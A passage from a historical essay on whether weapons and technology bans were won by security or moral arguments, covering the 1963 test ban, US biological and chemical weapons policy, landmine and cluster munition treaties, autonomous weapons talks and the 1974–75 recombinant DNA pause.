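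That October the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war and made both leaders more eager for an agreement. They and Macmillan arranged, through secret letters, to hold talks in Moscow. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced the talks and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Khrushchev accepted the idea of a limited ban on 2 July. When the Western negotiators, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, met him on 15 July, he ruled out even a single inspection, so they gave up on a full ban and completed the limited one in ten days.

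The treaty then needed the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the armed services, could probably have defeated it by testifying against it. In August they endorsed it on four conditions, known as safeguards: an "aggressive" programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring of other countries. The readiness programme alone cost at least $1.6 billion before Congress ended it in 1993. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19.

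### Kennedy's four reasons

On 26 July, the day after the negotiators finished the treaty, Kennedy gave four reasons for it in his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963).

Kennedy began with the chance to reduce tension between the superpowers. He said a full nuclear exchange lasting less than an hour could kill more than 300 million Americans, Europeans and Russians, and he spoke of checking a "slide toward final annihilation". This was an argument about human survival, though he added that the treaty would not reduce stockpiles, stop the production of weapons or restrict their use in war.

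Fallout was Kennedy's second argument for the test ban. He conceded that the number of resulting cancers might seem "statistically small to some" beside natural hazards. But he said that they were not natural, that the loss of one life or the malformation of one baby should concern everyone, and that the tests polluted the air of countries that had never consented to them. He also said that atmospheric testing led many countries to regard all nuclear powers as "equally evil", which is an argument about diplomatic reputation rather than health.

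Third, the treaty might help keep nuclear weapons from spreading to countries "stable and unstable, responsible and irresponsible". Finally, Kennedy argued that it would strengthen the United States. He said the country already had the weapons it needed, an unlimited arms race would make neither side safer, and the treaty banned "only those tests that we ourselves can police".

Three of Kennedy's four reasons are about war and weapons. He was trying to build enough public support to win Senate approval, so the list is evidence of what he thought would persuade voters and senators who worried about Soviet cheating. Fallout had one advantage over the other reasons, because most of its production would end when the superpowers stopped testing in the air, whereas any easing of tension or barrier to new nuclear states depended largely on what governments did next.

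### Two readings of the treaty

Hamblin argues in *Two faces of the Limited Test Ban Treaty* that the treaty was "above all an arms control agreement". He notes that in 1958, with a pause in testing approaching, the United States exploded 72 bombs and the Soviet Union 34, more than twice its total for the year before. The superpowers tested even more heavily in 1961 and 1962. Hamblin infers from this that scientific evidence of harm had a tiny effect on policy. Governments put a line about contamination into the treaty because they wanted to end the political problem that fallout caused, but they never had to decide whether the harm alone was a reason to stop testing.

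The rush of 1958 is good evidence for this. Fallout accumulates, so hurrying to test before a deadline partly defeats the purpose of a health measure. It makes sense, though, if a government wants to learn as much as it can before the rules change. The later surge is weaker evidence. Hamblin calls it a last hurrah before a ban that diplomats already planned to negotiate, but in 1962 the talks were deadlocked and Khrushchev had just rejected a limited treaty again. Both sides may simply have been testing because the arms race was at its height.

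In his book, Higuchi treats the same treaty as a response to a global environmental crisis. Nuclear states at first defined the danger of fallout only as acute sickness near the test sites. Scientists, Japanese consumers, parents and local campaigners gradually made it unacceptable to expose distant strangers to even a small risk. During the pause in testing, communities in places such as Minnesota and Wales checked their own food and found unusually contaminated wheat and milk, and officials had to admit that the scientific basis for their assurances was inadequate. Higuchi grants that policymakers still saw testing as a national security issue, but he finds that some leaders and advisers continued to object to fallout on moral grounds right up to the treaty. Most earlier work instead discussed the treaty as part of the US-Soviet nuclear rivalry, according to *Roundtable on Toshihiro Higuchi*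 (Holloway, Dorsey and colleagues, 2024).

The two historians agree on more than their conclusions suggest, since Hamblin accepts that fallout was a political problem and Higuchi accepts that security shaped the decisions. They disagree about whether concern about the harm itself influenced anyone in power.

The treaty's text is consistent with both explanations. The preamble mentions general disarmament, an eventual end to all nuclear tests, and the desire to "put an end to the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". The scope of the ban is just as ambiguous. Leaders who cared only about fallout would have banned tests in the air and under water but allowed contained underground tests. If leaders cared only about weapons but could not agree on inspections, they would have banned the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. These were largely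 the same tests, because debris that escapes into the air both exposes people to radiation and reveals the test. The clause on underground tests also fits both motives. It forbids any explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, where the debris could harm the neighbours or give them evidence of the test.

Deep space is a small exception. Tests there would have exposed few people to fallout, and Kennedy admitted that some might go undetected for the time being. Banning them makes more sense as arms control, but he also thought a cheater would gain little from them, so agreeing to the clause meant giving up very little.

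### What the negotiating record adds

The two explanations predict different behaviour at several points in the negotiations. If leaders had mainly wanted to end fallout, an atmospheric ban, which was on offer from April 1959, should have been their first choice. Both sides treated it as second best. Khrushchev refused it in 1959, which added no fallout because neither superpower was testing, but he refused it again in 1961 and 1962 while bombs were exploding in the atmosphere. American officials were still calling it a "fall-back position" in July 1962.

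Officials' private discussions also support Hamblin. The main American forums were the National Security Council and the Committee of Principals, made up of senior officials who dealt with arms control. In the documents that Burr and Montford selected, these officials argued mostly about Soviet cheating, the military balance, the spread of nuclear weapons and foreign opinion. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy in 1962 that a full ban would probably favour the United States, which was ahead in efficient warheads, and that an atmospheric ban would let it test underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. When the chairman of the Joint Chiefs questioned the atmospheric ban on 9 July 1963, Kennedy replied that "such a ban is to the advantage of the U.S."

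Kennedy regarded a Chinese bomb as a grave threat and instructed Harriman to sound out Khrushchev about joint action against China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev was unresponsive, but he had quarrelled with Beijing, and Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese by making them refuse a popular treaty. That July, the CIA briefed the Joint Chiefs on Khrushchev's possible motives, mentioning the spread of nuclear weapons, the dispute with China and the hope of cutting defence spending as tension eased in Europe. Burr and Montford's account of the briefing does not mention fallout.

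However, these 65 documents are all American, and editors interested in diplomacy and verification chose them. Higuchi also studied scientific committees and Soviet scientists, and reports a "continuous and robust" influence of fallout on policy between 1961 and 1963. Even the American documents show some of this influence, since the AEC planned its 1962 atmospheric tests with a limit on radioactive products to reduce fallout. But Kennedy's recorded worry about one Nevada test was that someone might photograph the mushroom cloud.

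Fallout seems to have mattered most in getting governments to start discussing tests. In 1954 Eisenhower complained to the National Security Council that everyone seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Four years later Dulles asked whether better weapons were worth the country's "moral isolation". In 1960 his successor, Christian Herter, and Herter's colleagues reminded other officials that international opinion was against testing. Khrushchev also believed the limited ban met the demands of world opinion. These men were talking about their countries' reputations, but the Bravo test, contaminated milk and the protests had done much to turn opinion against testing.

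Even people who wanted to continue testing seem to have treated fallout as a serious political problem. According to Higuchi, they promised a "clean bomb" that would produce little fallout, and American opponents of arms control developed underground methods to contain the fallout without giving up tests. Kimball and Boese observe that public pressure for a full ban weakened once testing moved underground, which suggests that many people had objected to the pollution more than to the weapons.

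Public concern explains less well why the ban came in 1963. The polls that Békés cites found 64% of Americans in favour of a test ban in 1957 and 61% in 1963. Over the same period, the superpowers went through the Cuban crisis, and Khrushchev fell out with China and dropped his demand for a full ban. Most plausibly, fear of fallout made testing harder for governments to defend, while security interests and the deadlock over inspections determined which ban they would accept and when.

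By the three markers, this is a mixed case that leans towards security. The public argument was about both cancer and nuclear war. Security officials dominated the forums that made the decisions, but the instrument was a published treaty that the Senate debated and approved in the ordinary way. The treaty cannot refute the military-value claim, because health arguments did not clearly defeat military ones. McNamara supported it on military grounds, and the Joint Chiefs got the underground tests they wanted. It also gives little support to the idea that a security framing was enough by itself, since security concerns had also led to the tests, the secrecy around the earthquake data and the quarrel over inspectors.

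### Testing after 1963

The superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere and have not resumed. France and China refused to sign the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Higuchi argues that the new norm against fallout put pressure on both, and notes that no country that has since declared itself a nuclear power has tested in the atmosphere. The treaty therefore greatly limited pollution and has lasted more than sixty years, though it came after serious contamination. It did little to limit weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union tested underground for about three more decades and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

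The United Nations adopted a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. President Bill Clinton signed it with the pen Kennedy used for the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Critics such as George W. Bush, then a presidential candidate, said nobody could verify or enforce it. By 2003, Burr and Montford write, monitors could detect explosions above one kiloton with high probability, so this objection was much weaker than it had been in 1963. Yet the United States has not ratified the treaty. China has not ratified it either, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the treaty cannot enter into force without all three.

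Most countries have nevertheless stopped testing. The last known nuclear test was North Korea's in 2017 (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). That restraint came under strain in autumn 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for such tests, and that some people took the order to mean nuclear explosions while others thought it was about missiles. Experts whom Losey interviewed for *Experts* (2025) warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. McNamara had similarly argued that a ban would preserve an American lead.

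*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia also threatened to resume testing, and that Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which both deny. *30 years later* (2026), by the physicians' organization IPPNW, maintains that every country that signed the comprehensive treaty is complying with it.

The old problem of hidden underground tests is part of this dispute. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. The blast imitated a decoupled explosion, the method of hiding a test that Latter described in 1959. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the blast to allegations that China is secretly testing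 this way. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites.

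## Were bans on weapons won by security arguments or by moral revulsion?

The 1963 test ban let the superpowers keep improving their warheads through underground tests. Later treaties outlawed whole kinds of weapon: germ weapons in 1972, poison gas in 1993, anti-personnel landmines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and, for the countries that have joined, nuclear weapons in 2017. Many people find all of these weapons disgusting, which may help explain the bans, but security officials also had a say. The American records on germ weapons are open.

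### Nixon's review of germ weapons

Biological weapons spread microbes or toxins (poisons made by living things) to harm people, animals or crops. The United States began making them during the Second World War. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist on such weapons, describes the program in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), a review of a history by Ed Regis. By the late 1960s the Army had bombs and spray tanks filled with anthrax and tularemia bacteria, several germs meant to sicken soldiers without killing them, and two toxins. In the largest of a series of Pacific trials in 1964, a cloud of bacteria 32 miles long travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious.

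In April 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a collection of official documents. President Richard Nixon's security adviser, Henry Kissinger, recommended a study, and officials from several departments wrote it. That October, National Security Council staff summarized the findings in a top secret paper.

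The staff saw little value in lethal germ weapons, whose effects were hard to predict or confine. Because infection takes time to appear and an attack might go unnoticed, retaliation in kind would come too late to achieve much. In an all-out nuclear war the germs would probably be redundant. Weapons that only made people ill seemed useful mainly against a poor country that could not hit back. The staff concluded that a full germ arsenal would do unacceptable political harm, with no military advantage to offset it. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured keeping only defensive research. When the council met on 18 November, it spent most of its time on chemical weapons, which suggests that the germ question was nearly settled.

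Security officials made the decision to give up germ weapons, and they argued that the nation's survival did not depend on keeping them. This was not a security framing in the strict sense, because nobody argued that survival depended on giving them up. The staff called the foreign germ threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable" and thought the government could do little about a secret attack beyond public health measures and better warning devices. The Joint Chiefs lost the argument to the Defense Secretary's own office, and no health agency played a leading part.

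Nixon (1969) gave other reasons in public, in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*. He said that germ warfare might cause global epidemics and harm future generations, and that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". This is close to a survival-of-humanity framing. Tucker considers the stated reasons false, because none of the germs in the American arsenal spread from person to person and field trials had shown their behaviour to be fairly predictable. Nixon's warning described the American stocks less accurately than it described what other countries might make, since smallpox and plague are contagious and the Soviet Union later developed both as weapons. The council's staff had also raised the concern about controlling germ weapons in secret a month earlier, so Nixon's speechwriters did not invent it.

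Tucker finds another motive more plausible. Germ weapons were cheap, and American planners may have feared that poorer countries would adopt them as a "poor man's atomic bomb" to offset the American nuclear arsenal. By renouncing the weapons, Nixon could suggest to other governments that they were not worth having, although the American trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, was making a similar argument to officials at the time. The staff noted in their summary that the agents were inexpensive and that almost any industrial nation could produce them, but they did not list the danger of imitation among the reasons for giving them up. Tucker's explanation is therefore a reasonable inference, but the summary does not confirm it.

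### How much did the sheep matter?

On 13 March 1968 a jet sprayed 320 gallons of the nerve agent VX over Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah. A faulty tank released some of it too high, and the wind carried it off the range. Smithsonian magazine's *How the Death of 6,000 Sheep Spurred the American Debate* recounts that the next morning a sheriff found dead sheep across Skull Valley, 27 miles away. About 6,400 died within a week, and ranchers slaughtered another 600 that could no longer walk or eat, according to Axios' *Flashback* (2024). Dugway spokesmen denied any recent test until a Utah senator released a Pentagon document that proved otherwise.

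Few people in Utah complained loudly, partly because the military was the state's largest employer. The affair became a national issue eleven months later, when Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, saw a television documentary about it. From May 1969 his hearings publicized the Army's open-air tests and its practice of loading old chemical weapons onto ships and sinking the ships. In July a nerve agent leak at an American base on Okinawa injured 24 people.

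The timing suggests that the scandal helped to start Nixon's review, since Laird asked for it two months after the documentary. The full study, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), listed accidents in testing, transport, storage and disposal among the sources of the controversy. But anger about the sheep does not seem to have determined which weapons Nixon gave up, because VX is a nerve gas and he kept chemical weapons. His formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced every use of germ weapons. For chemical weapons, it ruled out only striking first, and it exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. The country would keep its nerve gas to deter or answer a chemical attack.

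The outcry had a more direct effect in Congress. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) records that a law of 19 November 1969, the day after the council met, restricted the open-air testing, transport and disposal of lethal chemical agents and all biological ones. Congress extended the restrictions a year later. These rules treated nerve gas as a hazard to Americans living nearby, so a health framing did limit something the armed forces wanted to do, but it only restricted how they handled the weapon and let them keep it.

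The sheep scandal may also have helped to end the germ programme indirectly. Newspapers and officials had been using the label "CBW" for chemical and biological warfare together, so a scandal about one hurt both. Laird told his staff in 1969 to stop using the term, and the first item in Nixon's order abolished it. Once the two programmes had separate names, the government could give up one and protect the other. Tucker suspects that Nixon hoped to deflect criticism of the chemicals used in Vietnam while keeping the option of modernizing the chemical arsenal, which the Pentagon valued more than germ weapons. If he is right, public revulsion made a concession attractive, and the security review showed which concession gave up the least.

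### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a treaty against germ weapons in August 1969, and at the time of Nixon's speech only Canada had supported it. With American backing, the talks moved quickly. The Soviet Union had wanted one treaty to cover both chemical and germ weapons, but in 1971 it agreed to a separate treaty on germ weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Members may not develop, make or store germ weapons, and must destroy any they have.

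The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials could accept this because they saw little military value in biological weapons. If the United States would never retaliate with germs, a hidden Soviet stock did not seem to change the military balance much. They were more cautious about gas. In the 1970s the *Paper Prepared by the National Security Study Memorandum 192 Ad Hoc Group* defended keeping a chemical arsenal because nuclear weapons might not deter a chemical attack as credibly. National Security Council staff added that nobody could reliably verify any limit on chemical weapons. The argument that germ weapons had little military value therefore won the ban, but it also helps explain why the ban was so weakly enforced.

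The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, the same year a former deputy director of Biopreparat defected to the West. *Nuclear blindness*, an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, reports that in 1993 the United States and Britain were still openly challenging Russia about offensive work. Western experts had been unable to visit some Defence Ministry laboratories, and nobody outside knew what had happened to the germ cultures kept for wartime production.

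Regis called Nixon's decision naive because of this cheating. Tucker thinks that too harsh, and argues that many more countries would have built germ weapons if the United States had not discredited them, though this can't be tested. The convention now has nearly 190 members, and none of them openly claims a right to such weapons, yet the country with the biggest programme broke the rules for two decades. Members are still arguing about verification. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* reported that a working group had five negotiating days left to finish its proposals on verification and six other subjects before a review conference in 2027.

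### Why most armies stopped using gas

Revulsion is a more plausible explanation for the ban on chemical weapons, because armies had used them widely and knew they worked. Gas caused about a million casualties in the First World War, including more than 90,000 deaths. Most armies still avoided it afterwards, even in wars in which they burned whole cities.

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, the political scientist Richard Price explains the taboo through the history of moral arguments about gas, beginning with the Hague peace conferences. In 1899 governments at The Hague banned shells whose only purpose was to spread suffocating gas, at a time when no army relied on them. The American delegate, the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, refused to agree because he did not see why gassing men was worse than sinking their ship at night and leaving them to drown. His objection was fair, and it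 suggests that not everyone saw gas as uniquely cruel. But the declaration had set gas apart from other weapons before generals had much reason to defend it. From then on, governments had to justify using gas in a way they did not have to justify using artillery.

The habit of not using gas then strengthened the rule against it. BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, a radio interview with Price, explains that the public got used to images of civilians killed by bombing but never to images of civilians choking on gas. Even governments that used gas usually denied it, and their denials confirmed that using it was abnormal.

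The usual alternative explanation is deterrence. In the Second World War both sides had gas and expected the other to reply in kind. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, accept that deterrence mattered but deny that it alone explains the non-use of gas. The fear of retaliation did not stop either side from bombing cities, so something else must explain why they treated gas as a limit worth keeping. American forces also did not use gas against Japanese troops dug into Pacific islands, although Japan could have done little in return. Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, are more sceptical. They think deterrence, technical limits and the awkwardness of the weapons may all have kept chemical and biological warfare rare, and they call the 1925 treaty at best a qualified success.

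That treaty, the Geneva Protocol, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It did not ban making or storing them, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate, which turned it into a promise not to use them first. American chemical companies and the Army's chemical branch lobbied against it, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

During the Iran-Iraq War, Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops between 1983 and 1988. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the town of Halabja, killing several thousand people, mostly Kurdish civilians. Many governments wanted Iraq to avoid defeat and did little more than issue statements. This episode is the most damaging to any account that relies on the taboo against gas alone, because a government used gas for years, gained from it on the battlefield and faced only minor consequences.

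The taboo on chemical weapons has also suited powerful countries. From the 1930s to the 1980s, critics condemned these weapons as the poor man's bomb, a phrase that leaves out the bombs of rich countries. A government with nuclear weapons loses little when the world agrees that only uncivilized states use gas. Moral condemnation and the interests of powerful countries both supported the taboo, so historians cannot easily separate their effects.

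### The chemical convention and its inspectors

After the Iran-Iraq War, Western governments worried about how many other countries were acquiring chemical weapons. The Cold War was also ending. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted inspections on its own territory, which removed the main obstacle to a verified ban. In 1990 the superpowers agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks. In May 1991, soon after American forces had defeated Iraq without using gas, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would give up even the right to retaliate with chemical weapons once a treaty was in force. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in 1997.

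Members must declare and destroy their chemical weapons and the factories that made them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watch the destruction and visit civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. A member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, though none has ever done so.

The chemical industry's main American trade association helped to design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied the Senate to ratify it, even though visits to civilian plants could have exposed trade secrets and the industry had fought an earlier treaty in the 1920s. Its members wanted to distance themselves from poison gas. They also stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with non-members, as the ozone treaty had done with CFCs. The Senate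 approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons, completing the elimination of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members of the convention had declared. The convention has 193 members; Israel has signed without ratifying, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed. This is the most impressive of the five bans in depth, because several countries gave up large arsenals that their armed forces had defended for decades and let foreign inspectors observe the destruction.

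The ban on chemical weapons has not ended chemical attacks. In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and more than 1,400 by the American government's count. *The World's Red Line* (Price 2013) calls this the first major deadly chemical attack in an armed conflict in about 25 years, and notes that it moved foreign governments when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia brokered a deal, and Syria joined the convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In October 2013, Price (2013) argued that the attack was strengthening the taboo, since both sides in the war denied responsibility.

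Later events make that look optimistic. International investigators found that Syrian government forces used sarin and chlorine. In 2018 assailants used a nerve agent against a former Russian spy in England, and in 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using a choking agent in Ukraine. If every denial is treated as evidence for the taboo, hardly any secret attack can be evidence against it. A stricter test is whether governments have started openly defending the use of gas or rearming with it, and so far they have not.

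### Campaigners leave the disarmament forums

Campaigners against landmines began with much less official support. Soldiers and children alike can set off a mine, which may stay live for decades, and by the early 1990s mines were killing or maiming many thousands of people a year, most of them civilians. In 1992 six organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which made a purely humanitarian case. It talked about amputees and abandoned fields and treated the military balance as irrelevant.

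Such questions usually went to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms thought to cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. In 1996 they agreed only on tighter rules for using mines. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other diplomats by inviting any willing government to return to Ottawa the following year to sign a complete ban. The negotiators met outside the UN and could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. They refused an American request for an exception for South Korea's border, and 122 governments signed in December 1997.

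Campaigners also tried to weaken the military case for mines. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study, supported by serving and retired officers, in which it questioned whether mines had often made much difference in battle, and a group of retired American generals publicly endorsed a ban. A minister who wanted to sign on moral grounds could therefore tell the army that it was giving up little.

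The same thing happened with cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs. Some of these fail to explode and then act like mines. After Israel fired large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon in 2006, the members of the 1980 treaty again could not agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway started separate talks. Britain's Defence Ministry wanted to keep some of its cluster munitions, but Prime Minister Gordon Brown overruled it in May 2008. That December, Britain and more than 90 other countries signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

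Britain's decision bears on the military-value claim, that governments restrain useful weapons only under a security framing. Defence officials argued against the restriction and lost to a humanitarian case. However, the mine and cluster munition bans are not precautionary successes in the full sense, because governments adopted them after decades of documented injuries. They are evidence that a humanitarian framing can overcome military objections once the victims are visible, but it is harder to say whether it can do so before there are any victims.

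Campaigners tried the method on nuclear weapons from 2013, with three international conferences about what a nuclear explosion would do to people. They then went to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In July 2017, 122 governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it, and neither has any member of NATO, whose strategy relies on American nuclear weapons. More than 70 countries have joined, but nearly all of them had already promised under an older treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, so the new one adds few obligations for them. Its supporters hope that it will stigmatize the bomb as the 1899 declaration stigmatized gas. Stigmatizing gas took most of a century, and the major powers did not rely on gas for their defence when that process began.

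### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The mine ban substantially changed what its members did, and they have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. But the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it or the cluster convention, and some of Russia's neighbours that had joined began to regret it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention on 6 March 2025, the first country to do so. Twelve days later the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the mine ban. They said the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland made a similar case, pointing out that Russia uses mines and that Finland has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres to defend. After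 the required six months' notice, the three Baltic states left the mine ban on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

These governments used a plain national security framing, and it worked within ordinary politics. Their parliaments debated withdrawal and approved it by large majorities, in Finland by 157 to 18. The ministers also promised to go on protecting civilians under the laws of war. They argued that the danger from Russia now mattered more than the cruelty of mines, which they did not deny.

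Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing country is at war. In 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay, so bordering Russia was not enough by itself to make a country leave. None of the five countries that left has tried to leave the chemical or biological conventions, although all five border Russia.

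### Drafting rules for autonomous weapons

Campaigners are now trying to restrict autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. They argue mainly that nobody should give a machine power over life and death. Governments have discussed these weapons for 13 years under the 1980 treaty, which requires decisions to be made by consensus.

Support for rules on AI weapons is wide. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October 2026. A few days earlier, a Peruvian ambassador had proposed that members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) start negotiations and complete a draft by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years. A group of seven countries had wanted to finish in 2027.

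AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the 128 parties agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over two years, after talks in Geneva that ran into the early hours of 21 November. Some governments had objected to the word "negotiate". Most favoured a legally binding agreement, but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant to accept limits on themselves. The Stop Killer Robots coalition complained that the weakened mandate set no clear path to a binding treaty, and warned that armies are already deploying the technology.

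The conference president expects the talks to separate weapons that humanitarian law already forbids from those that governments could regulate. That would put experts on the laws of war in charge of the text, while the countries that build the weapons could still block it. If the talks fail, campaigners could take the issue to a forum that decides by vote, as they did with mines. They would probably get a stronger treaty, but the United States and Russia would probably not sign it.

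### Adoption, coverage and durability

| Ban | Members (approximate) | United States, Russia and China | International inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Nearly 190 | All members | None |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | 193 | All members | Yes |
| Landmines, 1997 | 160 | None | None |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | 110 | None | None |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | More than 70 | None | Civil nuclear sites, mostly under older agreements |

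Moral arguments did most to get the newer bans adopted. No defence ministry would have started the campaign against landmines, and a humanitarian framing allowed middle-sized countries such as Canada and Norway to lead. In 1969, public anger made existing US policy more politically damaging, but it did not determine which weapons Nixon gave up.

The three biggest military powers joined only the two bans that their own security officials had come to consider acceptable. Those officials had to conclude only that their country would be no less safe without the weapon. A security framing in the strict sense requires much more, namely a belief that the weapon threatens the nation's survival.

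Neither kind of argument guaranteed that a ban would last. Five countries openly gave notice and left the mine treaty when they felt threatened. The Soviet Union stayed in the biological convention and cheated for years, which was arguably worse because other members kept believing the ban was working. The chemical convention has done better than either at eliminating stocks, and its main advantage over the biological one is that inspectors can check what members declare. Those inspections resulted more from the end of the Cold War and the chemical industry's cooperation than from how anyone had described the danger.

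## Has a new technology been held back early on safety grounds alone?

Landmines, poison gas and fallout had all harmed people before governments limited them. The United States banned CFC sprays before anyone had measured damage to the ozone layer, but by then factories had been making CFCs for about four decades. Limits on a technology that is still new and has injured nobody are rarer. In 1971 Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner before Boeing had built one. In 1974 biologists put off some of the first experiments in genetic engineering. Since 2024 scientists have been urging one another not to make mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet.

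### The feared accident

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species. They used restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's San Francisco laboratory isolated one that leaves "sticky" ends, so that any two pieces it cuts can fit together, even if they come from different species. The combined DNA is called recombinant DNA. A biologist can insert a toad gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which then copies the toad gene as it multiplies.

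The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how this came to worry people. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer class that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned her supervisor, Paul Berg, and warned that the bacteria might carry a cancer gene into the human population. Mertz dropped the experiment, and Berg agreed to postpone it.

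There was little evidence about how likely this was. Fredrickson (1991) reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that several million people had received polio vaccine containing SV40, and that the available records showed no change in their cancer rates. He directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during the later controversy.

By the summer of 1973 Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had combined two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. Scientists who heard about it at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and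 experiments that linked genes from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories, who included Boyer and Cohen, admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the pause.

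### Matching containment to risk

The pause had lasted seven months when about 150 scientists from 13 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end it. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the strength of the containment matched the estimated risk (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*). Physical barriers such as filtered cabinets and airlocks would keep microbes in the laboratory. Scientists would also breed bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside it, so that an escape would do less harm.

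| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
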